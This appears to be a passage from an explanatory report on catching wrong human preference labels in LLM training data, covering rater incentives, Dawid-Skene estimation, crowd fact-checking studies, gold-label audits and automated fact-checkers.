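Suppose p and q are both 80%, so k is 0.36. A fully careful rater then matches the expert 68% of the time, and a rater who is careful on 80% of items matches 64.4% of the time. This difference is hard to detect. With repeated comparisons and δ at 0.02, these rates rise to 99% and 89.2%.

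On three of four real datasets, even an ideal expert check would have to cover about 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to separate careful from less careful work reasonably well. If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, the company might as well have the experts do the rating.

The model then adds pay. More effort costs the rater more, and the rater dislikes uncertain income. The company wants good labels at low cost. The main result describes how quickly the company's loss from not seeing effort shrinks as it checks more items (n):

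loss with a pass-or-fail bonus ∝ 1 / √(n log n)

loss with pay for each match ∝ 1 / n

Increasing the number of checked items from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its former size with a pass-or-fail bonus, and to 25% with pay for each match. No other payment scheme shrinks the loss at a faster rate than paying per match. A pass-or-fail bonus does worse because raters reduce their effort until they are only slightly above the pass mark, where bad luck can still cost them the whole bonus.

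These results assume that a rater is equally careful on every item, that the company can work out how the rater will respond to a contract, and that pay stays within fixed limits. *How Humans Help LLMs* supports them with proofs and simulations based on real preference data, but does not test the payment schemes on working raters.

A bonus for consistency depends most on the assumption that carelessness is random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, copies from the same AI, or trusts the same false page both times will give the same verdict twice and earn the full bonus.

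Expert checks can expose such errors, but a bonus for matching the expert may then reward guessing over careful work. Suppose that a careful rater is right on 35% of contaminated items and the expert on 90%. In the formula, k is −0.24, so the careful rater matches the expert 38% of the time, while a rater who tosses a coin matches 50% of the time. Careful raters would earn more than guessers only if they had a way of checking, such as lateral reading, that made them more accurate than chance.

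## How can wrong ratings be caught after they are given?

Even well-chosen and well-paid raters will give some wrong ratings, so developers also check ratings before training on them. Most checks compare raters with one another, which removes random mistakes cheaply. But when misleading content about an item is common, raters tend to agree on the falsehood, so a developer needs evidence from outside the group to notice the error.

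### What a majority vote hides

The simplest check is a majority vote. In the invented set of 1,000 comparisons, a majority vote among five raters raised overall accuracy from 75.5% to 87.1% but lowered accuracy on the contaminated items from 35% to 23.5%. Overall accuracy still rose because ordinary items outnumber contaminated ones nine to one.

The damage is easier to see in the number of errors.

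| Items | Errors, one rater | Errors, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 180 | 52 |
| Contaminated | 65 | 76 |
| Contaminated items' share of all errors | 27% | 59% |

The developer has paid for five times as many ratings, and most of the remaining errors concern a few topics. A reward model that recognizes those topics can learn the falsehoods.

Close votes can help identify some wrong ratings. About 26% of votes on ordinary items would split three to two, compared with 52% on contaminated items. If experts rejudged all 282 items with close votes, they would correct about 80 of the remaining 129 errors, including 34 on contaminated items. But this method depends on a fair number of raters rejecting the falsehood. If only 10% of raters chose the true answer, 8% of votes would be close and 59% would be unanimous for the false answer.

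### Estimating raters' error rates without gold labels

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, and it has been "a workhorse for crowdsourcing" ever since, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The method describes each rater by a table of error rates. For true-or-false verdicts, the table contains the share of true answers and the share of false answers that the rater accepts.

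The developer knows neither these rates nor the right answers, so the method alternates between estimating the two. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom and engagement, describes the steps. The method first uses the raters' votes to guess the right label for each item. It then calculates each rater's error rates as if those guesses were correct, and uses the rates to guess the labels again. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

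Suppose that half of the answers are true, and that the method has estimated the error rates of three raters. Ann accepts 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones. Ben and Cara are less reliable and each accept 60% of true answers and 40% of false ones. Ann marks an answer as false, and the other two mark it as true. The chances of this combination of verdicts are:

if the answer is true: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

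if the answer is false: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128

The probability that the answer is true is therefore 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.128), or 22%. The Dawid-Skene method rejects the answer, although a majority vote would accept it.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the Dawid-Skene method with majority voting in a simulation with three raters per item. When no rater was deliberately wrong, Dawid-Skene found the right label for 88.7% of items and majority voting for 85.4%. When raters' errors depended on which label was correct, the figures were 88.1% for Dawid-Skene and 79.4% for majority voting.

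The second result applies to raters who accept too many answers. If five raters each accept 90% of true answers and 45% of false ones, an answer that exactly three of them accept has only a 21% chance of being true (again assuming that half of all answers are true). The method can therefore correct for general gullibility even when every rater is gullible.

This method can't correct for a falsehood that raters believe on one topic. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and a false page that several raters consult breaks this assumption. In the set of 1,000 comparisons, all five raters have the same error rates, so the method weights them equally and returns the majority's verdicts. Accuracy on contaminated items stays at 23.5%. The method would also overestimate the raters' accuracy,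 at about 79% instead of 75.5%, because it counts many of their shared mistakes as correct.

The result can be worse than a majority vote if a whole project concerns a contaminated topic. Suppose that four raters trust false pages and are right on 20% of items, while a fifth consults original documents and is right on 90%. The votes would fit equally well if the four were right on 80% and the fifth on 10%. The usual assumption that most raters do better than chance selects this second, wrong explanation. The method then treats the fifth rater's vote for an answer as evidence against it.

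Researchers have built similar estimates into language model training. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) alternates between estimating how trustworthy each label is and updating both the model and the raters' reliability scores. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* also estimates reliability, and gives more weight to labels on which raters largely agree. Favoring agreement makes sense when errors come from carelessness, but it would reinforce a falsehood that most raters believe.

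### Can a crowd match professional fact-checkers?

Whether real people's mistakes cancel out depends on the subject and on who is in the group. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) had 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rate news articles from a set of 207. Facebook supplied the articles and chose most of them because its systems had flagged them as possibly misleading or because they were spreading widely. Participants read only the headline and opening lines and took about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

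Allen and colleagues combined the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight people correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and that of 22 people at 0.66. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. They conclude that a small, balanced crowd can match professionals.

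This comparison favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's rating and so easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, that person's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three. The crowd still did well for people who did no research, although Allen and colleagues stress that individuals often judged wrongly. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

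Political balance probably helped because raters on opposite sides make opposite mistakes. A developer can balance raters in the same way when it knows which way each group leans. This doesn't help with a fact like the date of a minor treaty, because no group of raters leans towards the right year.

A second experiment, described in *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), had less success with crowds. It collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that random and politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning models built on the crowd's ratings reached 68%, close to a fact-checker's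 69.4% on the same articles.

Sanderson and Tucker point to three differences between the experiments. Their articles came only from low-quality sites, were new, and were shown in full. Many of the articles in the earlier study were months or years old, so the facts were better established. Because these differences occurred together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. But a new story from an unreliable site is closer to a contaminated item than an old one that fact-checkers have already covered, so the second experiment is probably the better guide to such items, though neither experiment involved AI answers.

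### Aiming gold labels at the right topics

A developer can measure a mistake that raters share only by comparing their ratings with gold labels. The hidden items used for bonuses can also serve this purpose, but easy items are a poor test of whether raters can spot misleading content.

*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of filtering ratings with easy items. Each person rated 50 sets of images, five of which had unambiguous answers. The researchers removed people who failed these checks or who disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases, then discarded questionnaires with low agreement. These steps cut the number of ratings from 1.15 million to about 432,000 and raised average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.286 to 0.550.

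Agreement was bound to rise because the researchers had removed ratings for lack of agreement. These filters suit questions of taste, where carelessness is the main worry. On a factual project, a rater could pass five easy checks and still believe every popular falsehood. If the project contained many contaminated items, the rule about the majority could remove the raters who knew the correct answers.

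An audit for misleading content needs items that careful people are likely to get wrong. Good candidates are claims that fact-checkers have recently debunked, facts that changed in the past year, and obscure questions for which every search result seems to draw on one page. The gold label should come from an original document, such as the signed text of a treaty, because an expert who reads the same pages as the raters may repeat their mistake. Gold labels also go out of date. For example, "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" until February 2018.

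Random sampling can miss a contaminated topic. If a falsehood affects 1% of items, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The developer would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of including even one, and one item is too few to measure anything. Taking a separate sample from each suspicious topic is more efficient.

The developer then has to weight the results by the size of each group to estimate overall accuracy. Suppose that it flags 200 of the 1,000 comparisons as suspicious, and that these include 60 of the 100 contaminated ones. A single rater would be right on 66.5% of the flagged items and 77.75% of the others:

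overall accuracy = 0.2 × 66.5% + 0.8 × 77.75% = 75.5%

If the developer checked equal numbers from both groups and took a simple average, it would get 72.1% and underestimate its raters.

The number of gold labels needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose that the developer checks 100 ratings on one topic and finds 35 correct. The usual 95% confidence interval, which would contain the true accuracy in about 95% of such audits, is:

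p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.35 ± 0.093

The raters' accuracy on the topic is therefore probably between about 26% and 44%. Since the whole interval is below 50%, the developer can be fairly confident that the raters do worse than chance on this topic. The table shows the interval for other sample sizes when 35% of the checked ratings are correct.

| Ratings checked | 95% confidence interval |
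|---|---|
| 20 | 14% to 56% |
| 50 | 22% to 48% |
| 100 | 26% to 44% |
| 400 | 30% to 40% |

Twenty checks would be too few to show whether the raters do worse than chance, but 50 might be enough. The checks should cover different items, because raters who judge the same item may all have read the same false page about it. If five raters judge the same 20 items, their 100 ratings could provide little more evidence than 20 checks.

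Once an audit has found a contaminated topic, the developer could reverse all the labels on that topic, but only about 65% of them would then be right. It would be safer to discard the labels or pay specialists to rate the items again.

### Raters who contradict themselves

When gold labels are scarce, a developer can look for people who rate the same thing differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes one person who saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person saw two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and scored one 100 for harm and the other 0.

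The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure looks too high given the paper's appendix. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts. The filtering analysis repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

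Seventeen of 150 is 11.3%. The headline figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The reported shift of 13.2 points in mean ratings is also too large, because it is the difference between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

It is also doubtful whether the measure identifies bad raters. It compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who carefully separates a mild privacy question from a dangerous one will therefore have varied scores within that theme and may count as inconsistent, while a rater who scores every privacy prompt the same will look perfectly consistent. The paper does not establish whether filtering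 on this basis produces a better reward model.

Showing raters the same item again is a more direct test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimates that a basic version adds about 5% to the cost. Like a bonus for consistency, this can expose random clicking but not a false belief that raters share.

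### Reward models as a second opinion

Developers can also compare finished ratings with the scores of reward models trained on other data. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) did this for the HH-RLHF dataset, using a committee of eight leading reward models.

| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Share of the dataset |
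|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

In one comparison, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog what it needed over one that recommended a large bed and toys. No reward model's ranking matched the crowdworker's.

Three annotators examined 40 comparisons from each group. When every reward model and most of the annotators disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mistakes. In the other groups, people often had different tastes or both answers were bad. The committee of reward models is therefore a reasonable way to find clear errors, but a split committee is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

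Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight models rejected and removed comparisons about harmlessness where only one to three models agreed with the label. GPT-4o judged that a model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data in 77 of 100 comparisons. But reward models of this kind often learn from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, so some of the improvement may only mean that the cleaned data were closer to GPT-4o's preferences.

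The method also depends on the committee's members making different mistakes. If eight models each misjudged 20% of items, all eight would be wrong on the same item about once in 390,000 items if their mistakes were independent, but 20% of the time if their mistakes were identical. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the 20 top models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had been trained on very similar data. The committee came from the same leaderboard, so its eight votes may amount to far fewer independent opinions.

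When misleading content about an item is common, the reward models may have learned the falsehood from the web or from other raters, and they would then confirm the wrong labels. If all eight models rejected a correct label, the cleaning method would reverse it.

### Finding more errors like a known one

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined human checks with AI labelling to clean a collection of 40 million preference pairs. People first judged a small set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual questions, and for code they had an AI run the program. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

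The developers trained a reward model and tested it on these human labels. Wherever it did badly, they looked for similar comparisons in the unchecked data. If the reward model gave the answer people had chosen a probability p of 50% or less, they retrieved eight similar comparisons. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four when p is 60%. Several AI models then labelled the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled ones as examples. The developers repeated this process eight times, then used the resulting reward models and AI judges to filter the rest of the data without people.

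Most of the improvement came from human work. In a test of the first round, human filtering raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI models alone raised it by only 0.1. Giving the AI models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from AI filtering alone.

A separate test compared three ways of working, starting from a score of 71.0.

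| What the human raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and how to judge it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | +3.2 |

The raters worked on a different batch of data each time, and the batches could differ by up to 0.6 points before any human work. Differences between batches could therefore explain the gain of 0.4 points, but not the gain of 3.2. The test doesn't separate the effect of search from that of the AI assistants. The results are also the company's own, and an average benchmark score doesn't show how raters did on questions where the search results were false.

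Retrieving items similar to a known error could be very useful for topics where misleading content is common. If an audit finds that raters approved a wrong treaty date, the developer can look for every other comparison that mentions the treaty and have specialists check those first. But the audit needs a correct gold label to find the first error, and false pages in search results could make that label wrong too.

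### Checking every claim automatically

An AI system can also check the facts in an answer and compare the result with the rating. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published by Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, is an influential early example. It splits a long answer into individual claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, searches Google for the rest, and decides whether the results support each one.

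Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's ratings with those of crowdworkers who had labelled about 16,000 claims for an earlier study. The ratings matched on 72% of claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the crowdworkers right in 19. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the crowdworkers.

If SAFE and the crowdworkers were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been right on about 93% of claims and the crowdworkers on 77%. These figures are upper limits because the researchers did not check the verdicts on which the two agreed, some of which may have been wrong. The crowdworkers also judged claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so some of the crowdworkers' apparent mistakes may have been correct for the task they were given.

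Later systems use much the same steps. FIRE, which Zhuohan Xie and colleagues presented in 2025, either gives a verdict or searches again after each step, depending on its confidence level. This made it several times cheaper than earlier checkers at similar accuracy. Google DeepMind's Gemini-based checker, which also works claim by claim, was more accurate than a majority of unaided raters. Automated checkers now seem at least as accurate as general raters on ordinary facts.

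Automated fact-checkers are much less trustworthy when their search results are false, because a claim can have plenty of support and still be wrong. Yibing Du, Antoine Bosselut and Christopher Manning tested this in 2022 by adding invented documents to the collections that the fact-checkers searched and by altering documents already there. Accuracy fell significantly on all three benchmarks. The systems they tested were much weaker than current ones, but false passages also misled the newer models in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

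An automated checker might be most useful for choosing which ratings an expert should review. Suppose a developer runs one on the 1,000 comparisons, each rated by one person, and has experts settle every disagreement between the checker and the rater. Assume the checker is right on 90% of ordinary items but only 20% of contaminated ones, where it relies on false pages, and that its mistakes are independent of the raters'.

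| Items | Rater and checker disagree | Both wrong | Accuracy after the experts' corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (900) | 234 | 18 | 98% |
| Contaminated (100) | 41 | 52 | 48% |
| All (1,000) | 275 | 70 | 93% |

The experts would correct 175 of the 245 wrong ratings by reviewing just over a quarter of the items. But about three-quarters of the errors they didn't see would be on contaminated items. If the rater and the checker had read the same pages, they would more often both be wrong about the same item, and up to 65 contaminated items could pass with a false label.

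One advantage of an automated checker over a rater's click is that the developer can store the pages it used for each verdict. If one of those pages later turns out to be false, the developer can find every verdict that relied on it and recheck the matching ratings.
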